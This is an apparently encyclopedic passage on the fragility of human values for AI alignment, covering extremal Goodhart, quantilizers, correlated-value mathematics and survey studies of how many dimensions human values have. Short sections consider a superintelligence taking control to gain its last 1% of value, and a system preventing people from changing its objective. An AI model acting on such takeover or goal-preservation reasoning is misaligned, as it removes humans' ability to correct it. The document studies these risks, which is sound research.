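Researchers call this mechanism *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. As Carlsmith describes it, a slightly wrong objective may correlate with the right one across familiar options but stop correlating with it in a much larger search. The highest-scoring option is then no better, in expectation, than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter has very little value. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight. Its proponents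 would have to say much more about when and why the correlation fails.

Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation and not rely solely on training before deployment. One proposal is a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of actions instead of taking the best one. This makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the choice were random from all actions. If one action in a million exploits an error in the objective, the chance that the quantilizer picks such an action is at most 1 in 10,000.

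### Values that a machine has learned nearly right

A slightly wrong objective can also be safe under any amount of optimisation. Suppose its score for every possible future is within 0.01 of the true score. The future with the highest score is then at most 0.02 worse than the best one, since its score can be at most 0.01 too high and the best future's score at most 0.01 too low. This limit holds for any number of values, so an objective can do serious harm only if its score for some future is badly wrong.

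That guarantee covers scores for whole futures. Small errors in moment-to-moment rewards can add up, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example. An agent can get a large reward for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The designers' reward function is correct except that it also gives one twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate goal, which matters only as a means. The agent gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate goal, so it never moves on.

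Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that learned values would have gaps like those in Yudkowsky's examples. She thinks forgetting to include consciousness is the kind of mistake people make when they write down a definition, just as someone defining a face in words might forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also learns an imperfect concept of a face, but what it produces usually looks very much like one. She expects learned values to be imperfect in the same way, and thinks the resulting future might be a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

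Her critics reply that "nearly right" assumes a way to measure distance. Two descriptions of a good future that look almost the same to a person may be far apart in the machine's internal representation, and vice versa. A system can be excellent at predicting images or human behaviour without grouping things as people do. People who expect learning to succeed answer that richer training data would bring the system's concepts much closer to ours, at least for things like trees. The critics can accept this about trees and still doubt it about values, because nobody knows how to define or check them.

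Evidence from image recognition is mixed. Networks can recognise and draw faces very well, but when researchers freely adjust an image to excite part of a recognition network as strongly as possible, they often get meaningless high-frequency patterns. Drawing a typical face is a different task from finding the image with the highest possible face score, and the fragility argument concerns the second task. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about systems that do roughly what their training examples showed than about systems that search hard for the highest possible score.

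Grace and some of her critics also want different things from the answer. She is asking what will probably happen, while they think safety research exists to provide assurance. They compare it to engineering, where no one would approve a record-breaking bridge just because most earlier bridges stood up. A person could agree with Grace that learned values will probably be good enough and still refuse to rely on that prediction.

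### Whether people can correct the errors

Grace's other objection is that the examples assume an AI system takes over the world suddenly, with its values fixed forever. If AI systems instead become a growing part of the world while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. Companies and political processes already pursue aims that differ from broad human values, and laws and social pressure repeatedly correct them. Grace isn't entirely reassured by this, but she regards which happens faster as an empirical question that few people have analysed.

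Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a machine whose objective people can replace at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at the margin. They prove that this guarantees improvement if the top attributes are not all equally pressing, the machine does not change the world too fast between updates, and it does not waste resources, meaning that it lowers a neglected attribute only to raise one in its objective. Without the last condition, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. People must also remain able to change the objective, which a system intent on keeping its goals might try to prevent.

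Another fix in the same model is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain by its objective is then a real gain, if the objective values the included attributes as people do. This is difficult because the machine would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed.

### What fragility implies about seeking power

Carlsmith distinguishes what a superintelligence would do with the world from whether it would try to take control. Fragility mainly concerns the first question. If taking over is extremely easy, a system that would get 99% of what it wants in a future run by humans might still take over to get the last 1%. The same reasoning could apply to a system with very good values, unless those values include an aversion to taking control. More accurate values would then improve what happens after a takeover but might not prevent one.

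When a takeover is difficult and might fail, the fragility of value also affects whether a system has reason to attempt one. A system whose values differ slightly from ours may regard a future optimised by humans as nearly worthless, just as we would find its ideal future nearly worthless. It would then have little to lose by trying. This reasoning is weaker if humans would not push their future to an extreme, if the system's values include some respect for what others want, or if a modest amount of resources would satisfy it.

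In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith worries that the argument proves too much, because extremal Goodhart as usually stated sets no minimum on how large a difference in values must be to matter. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. If small differences are enough to destroy nearly all value, most people would be paperclip maximisers relative to each other. Someone whose values change slightly after reading a book might even become one relative to their earlier self.

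Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. One way to avoid it is to claim that people would converge on sufficiently similar values if they reflected long enough, but he considers this a strong empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Another is to deny that small differences in values are as destructive as the argument implies. In that case, whatever protects people from each other's slightly different values might also protect them from an AI whose values are close to theirs.

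## How correlation between values changes the count

The shares in the tables above are calculated on the assumption that a random goal's scores on different values are independent. As a simple example of how correlation changes them, suppose each score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, and any score above zero is acceptable. Each value then has p = 0.5, and if the scores are independent, the share of goals that pass on all n values is 2⁻ⁿ. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 1/2, the share is exactly 1/(n + 1). For 20 values, that is 1 in 21 instead of about 1 in a million.

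### A proof by symmetry

Suppose V and E₁ to Eₙ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and a goal's score on value i is (V − Eᵢ)/√2. Each score is normal with variance 1, and any two scores have a correlation of 1/2 because they share only V. Means, variances and correlations completely determine a joint normal distribution, so a result for these scores holds for any jointly normal scores with the same means, variances and correlations.

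Score i is positive exactly when V is larger than Eᵢ, so all n scores are positive exactly when V is the largest of the n + 1 draws. The draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The probability that all n scores are positive is therefore 1/(n + 1).

*Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) uses a formula that also covers other correlations. Once V is known, the scores are independent and each is positive with the same probability x, so the chance that all n are positive is the average of xⁿ over all possible V. When the correlation is 1/2, x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and this average is again 1/(n + 1).

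### Weaker and stronger correlations

For a correlation r between 0 and 1, let the score on value i be √r × V − √(1 − r) × Eᵢ. This is a *one-factor model*, because the single variable V accounts for all the correlation. For every score to be positive, √r × V must exceed the largest of the n terms √(1 − r) × Eᵢ. The largest of n standard normal draws is usually close to √(2 ln n), so V has to exceed about √((1 − r)/r) × √(2 ln n). The chance that a normal variable exceeds a large number t is roughly e to the power −t²/2. Substituting the threshold for t gives

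share of goals that pass ≈ n^(−(1 − r)/r).

Pinasco and colleagues prove that this is right up to factors that depend on the logarithm of n, so the share falls as a power of n instead of exponentially. The exponent is 4 when r = 0.2, 1 when r = 0.5 and 0.25 when r = 0.8. The table gives the actual shares, calculated from the average of xⁿ.

| Correlation between every pair | 20 values | 100 values |
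|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million (20 bits) | 1 in 10³⁰ (100 bits) |
| 0.2 | 1 in 330 (8.4 bits) | 1 in 52,000 (15.7 bits) |
| 0.5 | 1 in 21 (4.4 bits) | 1 in 101 (6.7 bits) |
| 0.8 | 1 in 5.5 (2.4 bits) | 1 in 9 (3.2 bits) |

Even a weak common factor makes a large difference. A correlation of 0.2 between two values would be easy to miss in a scatter plot, yet it removes more than half of the 20 bits for 20 values and 84 of the 100 bits for 100 values. The power law is only a rough guide at these sizes. With r = 0.2, it predicts that going from 20 values to 100 divides the share by 625, but the true figure is about 160.

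Correlation also raises the share when the values are stricter. If each of 20 values has p = 0.1, the share is 1 in 10²⁰ under independence but about 1 in 2,300 with a correlation of 1/2. *A remark on quadrant normal probabilities in high dimensions* (Rinott and Rotar, 2001) studies how this probability behaves for any threshold, and its formula contains the same ratio (1 − r)/r.

### More than one common factor

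The power law depends on one factor connecting every value to every other. Suppose instead that 20 values fall into four unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 1/2 inside each group. Each group passes with probability 1/6, so all four pass with probability 1/6⁴, or 1 in 1,296. Each additional group of five divides the share by 6, so a hundred values in 20 groups leave about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵. This is far more than the 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred independent values, but the share again shrinks exponentially, now with the number of groups.

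*On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, proves a lower bound that holds for every pattern of correlation. The chance that all n scores are positive is at least 2⁻ⁿ × e^((n − s)/π), where s is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of the correlation matrix. If the scores are independent, s = n and the bound is exactly 2⁻ⁿ. For 20 scores with correlations of 1/2, s is 1.9 and the bound is 1 in 3,300, well below the true chance of 1 in 21. When values compete, s can exceed n, and the bound then falls below 2⁻ⁿ.

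Since s is always positive, this bound never exceeds 0.69ⁿ. Knowing that values are correlated is therefore not enough to rule out exponential decline in the share. One also has to know that a few factors connect the whole list, and that the number of factors stays small as the list grows.

### Failures that come together

A common factor also makes a goal more likely to fail on every value. In the symmetry proof, the number of values a goal gets right is the number of Eᵢ that are smaller than V. V is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 draws, so with a correlation of 1/2, every count from 0 to n is equally likely. With 20 values, 1 goal in 21 gets all of them right and 1 in 21 gets none right. If the values were independent, each of these outcomes would occur for about 1 goal in a million.

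Lenders face the same problem with borrowers. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, uses the one-factor model for a pool of loans to show that, if each borrower's chance of default stays the same, higher correlation raises both the chance that everyone defaults and the chance that nobody does. The expected number of defaults does not change.

A random goal matches 10 out of 20 values on average, whatever the correlation between them. If the values are independent, 96% of goals match between 6 and 14 of them, and 2% match 5 or fewer. With a correlation of 1/2, those figures are 43% and 29%.

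The rule for combining values determines whether this trade is worthwhile. If a goal must get all 20 values right, correlation helps enormously. If 12 are enough, it raises the share of goals that pass from 25% to 43%. But if 8 are enough, it lowers the share from 87% to 62%, because most goals would pass if the values were independent, and correlation makes more of them fail badly. Correlation should therefore worry anyone who thinks that a mediocre future is acceptable and that most goals would lead to one.

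The common factor, V, also changes what developers need to control. With a correlation of 1/2, a goal with V = 0 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 values right. At V = 2 the chance is 63%, and at V = −2 there is a 63% chance of getting all of them wrong. Nearly all the acceptable goals have an unusually high V, so a developer who could reliably raise V would have done most of what is needed to get all 20 values right, and one who lowered it by mistake would have damaged all of them at once.

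### When too much is also wrong

So far, a score has been acceptable if it is high enough, and a strong common factor can raise every score above the threshold. The result is very different if a score can also be too high.

Now suppose a score of zero is exactly right and any score within 0.5 of zero is acceptable. If the scores are independent, each is acceptable with probability p = 0.38, and about 1 goal in 220 million is acceptable on all 20 values. With a correlation of 1/2, half of each score's variance comes from V and half from its own Eᵢ. Even at the best possible V, each score is acceptable only 52% of the time because Eᵢ still varies. The scores are independent once V is fixed, so the share of goals that are acceptable on all n values is at most 0.52ⁿ, which is 1 in 470,000 for 20 values and 1 in 2 × 10²⁸ for 100.

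The same argument works for any correlation below 1. A common factor cannot correct the part of each score that is specific to one value, so the share still shrinks exponentially as values are added, but more slowly. In this example, correlation reduces the number of bits per value from 1.4 to no less than 0.94. When the acceptable range had a limit on one side only, the same correlation reduced the total for 100 values to 6.7 bits.

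Which rule fits depends on what the scores measure. If they measure how good a future is for friendship or knowledge, more is usually better and a minimum makes sense. If they are the weights in a goal, only their proportions matter, as in the earlier picture of goals as directions, and a goal with far too much weight on happiness may sacrifice freedom for it. A factor that raised the weight of all human values relative to paperclips would help, but wouldn't get the human values into the right proportions with one another.

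### Counting dimensions by their variance

People who call values low-dimensional usually summarise correlations with a single number. The variance along each principal component is an *eigenvalue* of the covariance matrix, the table of how every pair of values varies together. One common summary of the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ is the *participation ratio*:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is k. As *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains, lowering one of the k slightly gives a ratio between k − 1 and k, so the ratio is a soft count of the eigenvalues above zero.

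Another summary is e raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total. If the shares are s₁ to sₙ, the entropy is the sum of −sᵢ ln sᵢ. This also gives k for k equal eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses both measures to study how varied language models' writing is. It notes that they can disagree when there is a heavy tail of small eigenvalues, because the entropy measure is more sensitive to the tail.

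The participation ratio and the entropy measure can give very different counts. A hundred values with a correlation of 1/2 between every pair have one eigenvalue of 50.5 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.5. The participation ratio is then 3.9, and the entropy measure is 19. As more values are added at the same correlation, the participation ratio approaches 4 from below, while the entropy measure grows without limit.

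Neither number determines the size of the target, because the size also depends on which scores count as acceptable. These hundred values require 6.7 bits when each score only has to be above zero, and at least 94 bits when each has to be within 0.5 of zero. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the eigenvalues can give both answers.

### Twenty values, three large components

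Suppose 20 values each have a variance of 1, and the three largest eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 8, 5 and 3, while the other seventeen are each 4/17 (about 0.24). The first three components account for 80% of the total variance of 20. The participation ratio is 400/98.9, or about 4.0, and the entropy measure is 6.6.

The count also depends on how much of the variance the components must explain. In this example, three components are enough for 80%, but 90% takes 12 and 95% takes 16. A commenter on the LessWrong post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* guesses that fewer than ten components would explain a very large part of the variation in how people judge actions, and that the number needed for 95% would not be very big. Data like these would fit the first guess but not the second.

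*Rate-distortion theory* brings tolerance into the count. It asks how many bits a sender needs to describe a random draw so that the receiver can reconstruct it with no more than a given error. Suppose a component has variance λ and the receiver can tolerate a typical error of t. The component's spread is √λ, so the description has to distinguish about √λ/t different positions, which takes log₂(√λ/t) bits. If the spread is smaller than the tolerance, the receiver can simply assume the average value and needs no bits. The total is

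bits = sum of ½ log₂(λᵢ/t²), counting only the positive terms.

*Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) describes t² as a water level. Components whose variance is below the water level get no bits.

| Tolerance t | Components that count | Bits for the 20 correlated values | Bits for 20 independent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 26 | 40 |
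| 0.1 | 20 | 52 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 72 | 86 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the squared tolerance is 0.25, just above the seventeen small eigenvalues, so only the three large components count. They take 2.5, 2.2 and 1.8 bits to specify. The small components start to count when the tolerance falls below about 0.49, their standard deviation. At 0.05, all 20 components count. The three large ones take 16 bits in total and the seventeen small ones take 56, although the small ones hold only a fifth of the variance.

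Halving the tolerance adds one bit for every component that already counts. In this example, each halving adds three bits as long as the tolerance stays above 0.49, and 20 bits below that. The dimension measured this way is therefore 3 or 20, and each is correct for its range of tolerances.

Once every component counts, correlation saves 14.3 bits however small the tolerance becomes. The target is about 20,000 times larger than it would be with independent values, but each further halving of the tolerance shrinks it by a factor of a million, with or without correlation.

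The formula gives the average number of bits needed per draw when many draws are described together. This is not quite the same as the size of one target, but the two are close here. If the right goal is a typical draw from the distribution, another random draw has about a one in 2⁷⁵ chance of having an average squared error of at most 0.05². That is 75 bits, compared with 72 from the formula.

Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, found the same kind of dependence in statistical models. Their definition uses the number of observations to set the resolution, since more data allow finer distinctions between parameter settings. Only eigenvalues above a cutoff count, and the cutoff falls as the number of observations increases. In their simulations of simple neural networks, the effective dimension was much smaller than the number of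 parameters, even with large amounts of data. They also show that the effective dimension approaches the number of parameters as the data grow, provided every parameter has some effect of its own, but does so slowly if the eigenvalues are very unequal.

### A separate tolerance for each value

The rate-distortion formula limits only the total error, so it allows a large error on one value if the others are accurate enough. The fragility thesis suggests a separate limit for each critical value. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of limit in *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints*, using two sets of three correlated variables with nearly identical eigenvalues. With a limit on the total squared error, both sets need 1.83 bits. With separate limits that add up to the same total, one needs 2.14 bits and the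 other 2.29. Separate limits can never reduce the number of bits needed, and they make that number depend on which variables are correlated as well as on the eigenvalues.

Chen and colleagues consider the case where all the correlations are equal and every variable has the same tolerance. They find that the best description uses a single number for the whole list if the squared tolerance plus the correlation is more than 1, and as many independent numbers as there are variables if the sum is less than 1.

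At a tolerance of 0.5, the threshold is a correlation of 0.75. With a correlation of 0.9, 160 variables need 1.3 bits in total, compared with 160 if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, 120 variables need 44 bits instead of 120. A correlation of 0.6 would count as strong in most studies of people, but each additional variable still adds about a third of a bit. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.99, so even the 160 variables with a correlation of 0.9 would all count separately.

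### Correlated across which goals

A correlation always describes some population. The amounts of flour and water are correlated across the recipes in a cookbook. But if a bakery's machine dispenses them through separate valves, a fault in one valve doesn't affect the other, so the errors in the two amounts may be uncorrelated. Working out how often the machine makes good dough requires the correlation between these errors rather than the correlation across recipes.

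The target volume also depends on how values vary across the goals that training might produce, but most available data describe other populations. For example, *Answering the persona, not the person* calculates the participation ratio of 15 survey answers from 12,442 people, and of the answers two language models gave while simulating those people. The human figure describes how people differ from one another, as do the factors that psychologists find in questionnaires about values. The commenter who expected fewer than ten components was considering another population, possible actions rated by how good people think they are.

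The number of values that vary independently could be higher or lower in trained systems than in people. Values that nearly everyone shares, such as an aversion to torture, barely show up in data on how people differ, but they might vary widely between trained systems. But two traits that are unrelated in people might rise and fall together in a language model, and some fine-tuning experiments do shift many traits at once. If a single factor determines most of a model's values, the one-factor calculation applies, and the chance of total failure is higher.

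Measures of effective dimension also leave out the average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* subtracts the mean before calculating either measure, so its results don't reflect whatever all the texts share. If every trained system neglected the same value to the same degree, that value would add nothing to the participation ratio, but every system would still miss the target. A smaller bias can also make the target much harder to hit. In the example with 20 values, hitting the right goal takes about 17 more bits if it is five standard deviations from the average along one of the small components than if it is one standard deviation away.

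Estimating the right correlations would take many training runs, since each run produces one goal. Ten trained systems can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions, and the participation ratio is never larger than the number of directions. A study of ten systems would therefore find at most nine dimensions, even if the true number were a hundred. The systems would also have to resemble the one people are worried about. The Arbital editors expect happiness and freedom to stop being correlated when something optimises hard for one of them, and measuring the correlation in weaker systems would not reveal that.

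## How many dimensions human values show in psychology and surveys

Estimates of how many dimensions human values have range from two to 19. Most come from questionnaires and describe how people or countries differ from one another. Critics of the small-target argument can cite the lower estimates, which suggest that a few numbers capture much of what distinguishes one person's values from another's. But the estimates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask and how they count dimensions, and they leave out any value that everyone shares equally.

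### From answers to a count

According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), the most commonly used model of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His later questionnaires consist of short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature. Respondents rate how much each portrait resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating or correct for this in some other way.

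Researchers then calculate the correlation between every pair of questions. A questionnaire with 57 questions has 1,596 pairs, which is too many to interpret by eye, but several methods can simplify them.

*Multidimensional scaling* turns the correlations into a map. Each question is a point, and a program places questions with high correlations close together and questions with low or negative correlations far apart. The researcher chooses how many dimensions the map has, usually two, and then draws borders around groups of questions that seem to express the same value. A number called *stress* measures how much the map distorts the correlations.

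Factor analysis looks for a small set of underlying scores, called factors, that would explain why answers to some questions are correlated. In *exploratory factor analysis*, the researcher infers from the data which questions belong to which factor. In *confirmatory factor analysis*, the researcher states in advance which questions measure which value, then checks whether such a model could have produced the observed correlations. The model allows for noise in people's answers, so it can be used to estimate how strongly two values would correlate if the questionnaire measured them perfectly. Two values count as separate if that correlation is clearly below 1.

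A map of values can have fewer dimensions than values. A researcher can find 10 or 19 separate values and plot them all in two dimensions, just as a map of Europe has two dimensions however many countries it shows.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz defines values as broad goals that vary in importance and guide a person's life. In 1992 he proposed that every society recognises ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people one is close to, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. He derived the list from three requirements all people face: meeting their biological needs, coordinating with others, and ensuring their groups survive.

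The theory arranges the ten values in a circle. Someone who defies authority acts on self-direction and stimulation but against conformity, so self-direction and stimulation are neighbours, and conformity is on the opposite side. The circle has two axes, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). The four ends of these axes are called the higher-order values.

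Researchers first found evidence for the circle by mapping samples from more than 60 countries and judging by eye where one value ended and the next began. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004) carried out the first statistical test in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, using answers from 10,857 people in 27 countries. Their models supported the ten values and the claim that these blend into one another, though the circle was less regular than the simplest version of the theory implied.

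Later studies divided the circle more finely. *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (2012) split five of the original ten values in two, which gave 15 distinct values in data from 10,439 people in Poland. For example, it split universalism into protecting the environment and concern for society.

In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) raised the number of values from ten to 19. They looked for distinct ideas within each of the ten definitions, checked them against maps from 344 earlier samples, and wrote a new questionnaire with three questions for each proposed value, which 6,059 people in ten countries answered. The first model narrowly missed one of the usual standards of fit, so the researchers dropped nine of the 57 questions and moved another to a neighbouring value. The revised model fit acceptably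 in the nine samples that used a six-point scale and slightly worse in the six that used an 11-point scale. On the maps, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region in 80% of the samples.

Most of the participants were students, and the researchers recruited whoever was convenient. Much larger studies have since supported the 19 values. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, in which a revised questionnaire measured the 19 values reliably in most groups. The paper's own study covered 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60. It broadly supported the 19 values, the four higher-order values and the circle, although some values were not where the theory predicts. The three questions about humility had a reliability of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for protecting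 nature.

### When neighbouring values merge

Researchers can tell fewer of Schwartz's ten values apart with a shorter questionnaire. The European Social Survey has limited space, so it uses 21 of his portraits, or about two per value. When researchers fitted a confirmatory model to the answers, the estimated correlations between some neighbouring values were close to 1 or above 1. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so an estimate above 1 suggests a problem with the model. Only hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security were clearly separate. One group of researchers merged the other six values into three pairs, which left seven values.

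Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013), in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, trace the problem to the choice of questions. Schwartz had picked varied questions to cover each value's whole definition. For power, one question describes someone who wants to be rich, and two others describe someone who wants to be in charge. Wanting to be rich may correlate with achievement as much as with wanting to be in charge. If questions about one value correlate better with questions about a neighbouring value than with each other, a model that keeps the two sets apart can fit the data only by making the values almost identical. Using the full 40-question version, Saris and colleagues found they could measure 15 narrower values separately.

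Researchers working with one theory have distinguished seven values with 21 questions, 15 with 40, and 19 with 57. Part of this increase comes from the method, because a value generally needs at least two questions to form its own factor.

### Three factors from 30 words

Other researchers start from a list of words. Aluja and García (2004), in *Relationships Between Big Five Personality Factors and Values*, gave 636 students at a Spanish university 30 nouns that name values and asked how important each was in their lives. After removing five nouns, they found three components, which they named social power (including power, prestige and money), order (including order, neatness and responsibility) and benevolence (including honesty, solidarity and justice).

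The three components account for only 38% of the variation in the students' ratings, which is too little to conclude that their values have just three dimensions. The share is much lower for some words, such as friendship (22%) and freedom (17%), so a student's position on all three components is a poor predictor of how much that student values freedom. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since each rating is a single answer to a single word, but the study doesn't show how much.

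Aluja and García also chose the nouns. None of the 25 they kept refers to pleasure or excitement, so no component for hedonism or stimulation could appear.

### Two axes for whole countries

The best-known low estimate comes from the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, politics, work and family in many countries since the early 1980s. Its cultural map places each country on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based on questions, listed in *Inglehart's values*, about how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion can be justified, and how proud people are of their nationality. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, trust and quality of life.

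World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) states that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions of cross-cultural variation". Inglehart and Welzel (2005) give the measurement behind this claim in *Exploring the Unknown*. Two dimensions account for over half of the variance between countries in more than 20 variables, and they appeared again when researchers added 23 countries to the analysis. With only ten questions, the share rises above 70%, partly because of which questions are used. As *World Value Survey Data* notes, the surveys contain several hundred variables, and researchers can keep the ones that capture the two axes best.

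Both figures describe variation between countries. Most of the disagreement about values could be between people in the same country, which averaging each country's answers removes. As an invented example, suppose a survey has 20 questions, and differences between countries account for only a tenth of the variance in each. One factor produces the country differences on half the questions, and another produces them on the rest. Within each country, people's answers to different questions are independent. The participation ratio, the soft count of dimensions defined earlier, is then about 18 for individual people. If we average the answers of 1,000 people in each country, nearly all the individual variation cancels out, two factors explain 99% of what remains, and the participation ratio is 2.0. A two-dimensional map of countries is therefore compatible with people who differ from each other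 in many ways.

### Two, seven or 19 from one study

Even for individual people, a single set of answers can support very different numbers of values. Schwartz and colleagues found that the data behind their 19 values could also be divided into the original ten values in 13 of the 15 samples, and into the four higher-order values in all 15. They conclude that researchers may divide the circle of values into 19, ten, four or two parts, depending on how much precision they need. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, go further and say the circle can be partitioned in any number of ways. Schwartz has compared it to the continuous range of colours. People can divide a rainbow into seven bands or 70, and the number depends on how finely they choose to divide it.

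The published correlations show that the 19 values vary along more than the circle's two axes. If two numbers fully determined a person's score on every value, each value would be a direction on a flat page, and the correlation between two values would be the cosine of the angle between them. With 19 directions in 360°, at least two would be within 19° of each other, which means a correlation of about 0.95 or higher. But Schwartz and colleagues report that none of the 171 correlations between their 19 values was above 0.80, even after correcting for noise. The values can still be drawn on a flat map because the scaling method is designed to preserve only the order of the correlations, not their size.

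The same correlations also give an estimate of the participation ratio. For 19 values that each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 19² divided by the sum of the 361 squared entries in the correlation matrix. In the samples with the six-point scale, correlations between different values averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the average squared correlation is 0.18² + 0.23², or about 0.085. The squares of the 342 off-diagonal entries add up to about 29, and those of the 19 diagonal entries add up to 19, so the participation ratio is about 361/48, or 7.5. In the samples with the 11-point scale, it is about 6.5.

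A single study therefore gives two dimensions if we count the axes of its map, about seven if we use the participation ratio, and 19 if we count the values that a model can separate. Seven is the closest of these to the effective dimension relevant to the small-target dispute, but the examples with different tolerances showed that the smaller components also matter once the tolerance is tight enough.

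An extra dimension can also come from the questionnaire. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, mapped Schwartz's 19 values together with six values from a rival theory. The two-dimensional map fitted poorly, with a stress of 0.25. A third dimension lowered the stress to 0.16, and a fourth to 0.11. But the third dimension mostly separated the questionnaire that used portraits from the one that asked people to rate the importance of single values. The researchers think this dimension probably reflects how the questions were presented.

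### What the questionnaires leave out

Researchers also decide which values to ask about, and they often drop questions that don't fit neatly into one group. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) tried to recover Schwartz's ten values from a Dutch survey that uses psychologist Milton Rokeach's older list of 36 values. They recovered eight, four of which had only one or two questions each. Power and tradition were missing because Rokeach's list did not cover them well enough.

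Their comparison also works in the other direction, since it identifies items on Rokeach's list that Schwartz's scale leaves out. One is true friendship, which they list as potentially related to six of the ten values. Others are self-respect and inner harmony. They excluded happiness themselves, on the grounds that it is a concept or an emotion, not a value. (The Dutch word can also mean luck.)

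Similarly, health is not one of the 19 values in the study by Schwartz and colleagues. Questions about health did not consistently group with either type of security, and they concluded that it is a separate value whose meaning may vary considerably between cultures.

These decisions are reasonable for building a reliable scale, because a question related to six values does little to separate them. But friendship and health are both on Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, and people would presumably object to a future without either. The factors are tidy partly because researchers removed things that matter but are hard to classify.

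### Whether narrow values predict more than broad ones

Researchers have tested whether splitting broad values into narrower ones makes a practical difference by comparing how well each set of values predicts beliefs and behaviour. The table shows the share of variation that each set explains. The first two rows come from Schwartz and colleagues, who compared the 19 values with the original ten, using only the values relevant to each belief. The rest come from Hanel and colleagues, who compared the 19 with the six values of the rival theory.

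| What researchers tried to predict | Broader values | 19-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Belief that homosexual couples should have the same rights as married couples (gender also included) | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Helping others | 6% | 14% |
| Mental health | 3% | 16% |
| Environmentally friendly behaviour | 8% | 23% |

The narrower values do better in every row. The gains are small in the first two rows, where both sets cover the same circle. The larger gains in the other rows may partly reflect differences between the questionnaires, since the six-value one had 18 questions and the 19-value one had 57. Hanel and colleagues studied only psychology students, most of them women, and relied on the students' own reports of their behaviour.

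A single narrow value sometimes matters much more than the totals suggest. In Hanel and colleagues' sample, valuing nature had a correlation of 0.48 with environmentally friendly behaviour, while the other two parts of universalism (concern for equality and justice, and tolerance of people who are different) each had a correlation of 0.22. Valuing nature therefore explained 23% of the variation in that behaviour, compared with about 5% for each of the other two.

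Parts of a broad value can relate to the same variable in opposite directions. In an earlier Italian study, universalism correlated only weakly with age (0.09). When Schwartz and colleagues measured its parts separately in a similar sample, older people cared more about nature (0.26) and about equality and justice (0.17), but less about tolerance (−0.13). Each of the 19 values also differed from its neighbours on the circle in how strongly it related to at least two of 22 other variables, such as age, religion or attitudes to war.

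The circle still has some use for predicting behaviour. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019) cites several studies in which behaviours that express values followed the same circular pattern as the values themselves. A rough position on the circle is informative, as the critics' reply from correlation requires, but it leaves out differences that some behaviours depend on.

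### Values that everyone shares

A value that everyone holds to the same degree adds nothing to any of these counts. For example, almost everyone wants to avoid agony. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people how important this is to them, and all of them answer 6. The answers have zero variance and zero covariance with the answers to every other question. Adding the question to a principal component analysis of the covariance matrix adds an eigenvalue of zero, which leaves the participation ratio unchanged. An analysis based on correlations cannot include the question, because calculating its correlation with anything would require dividing by zero.

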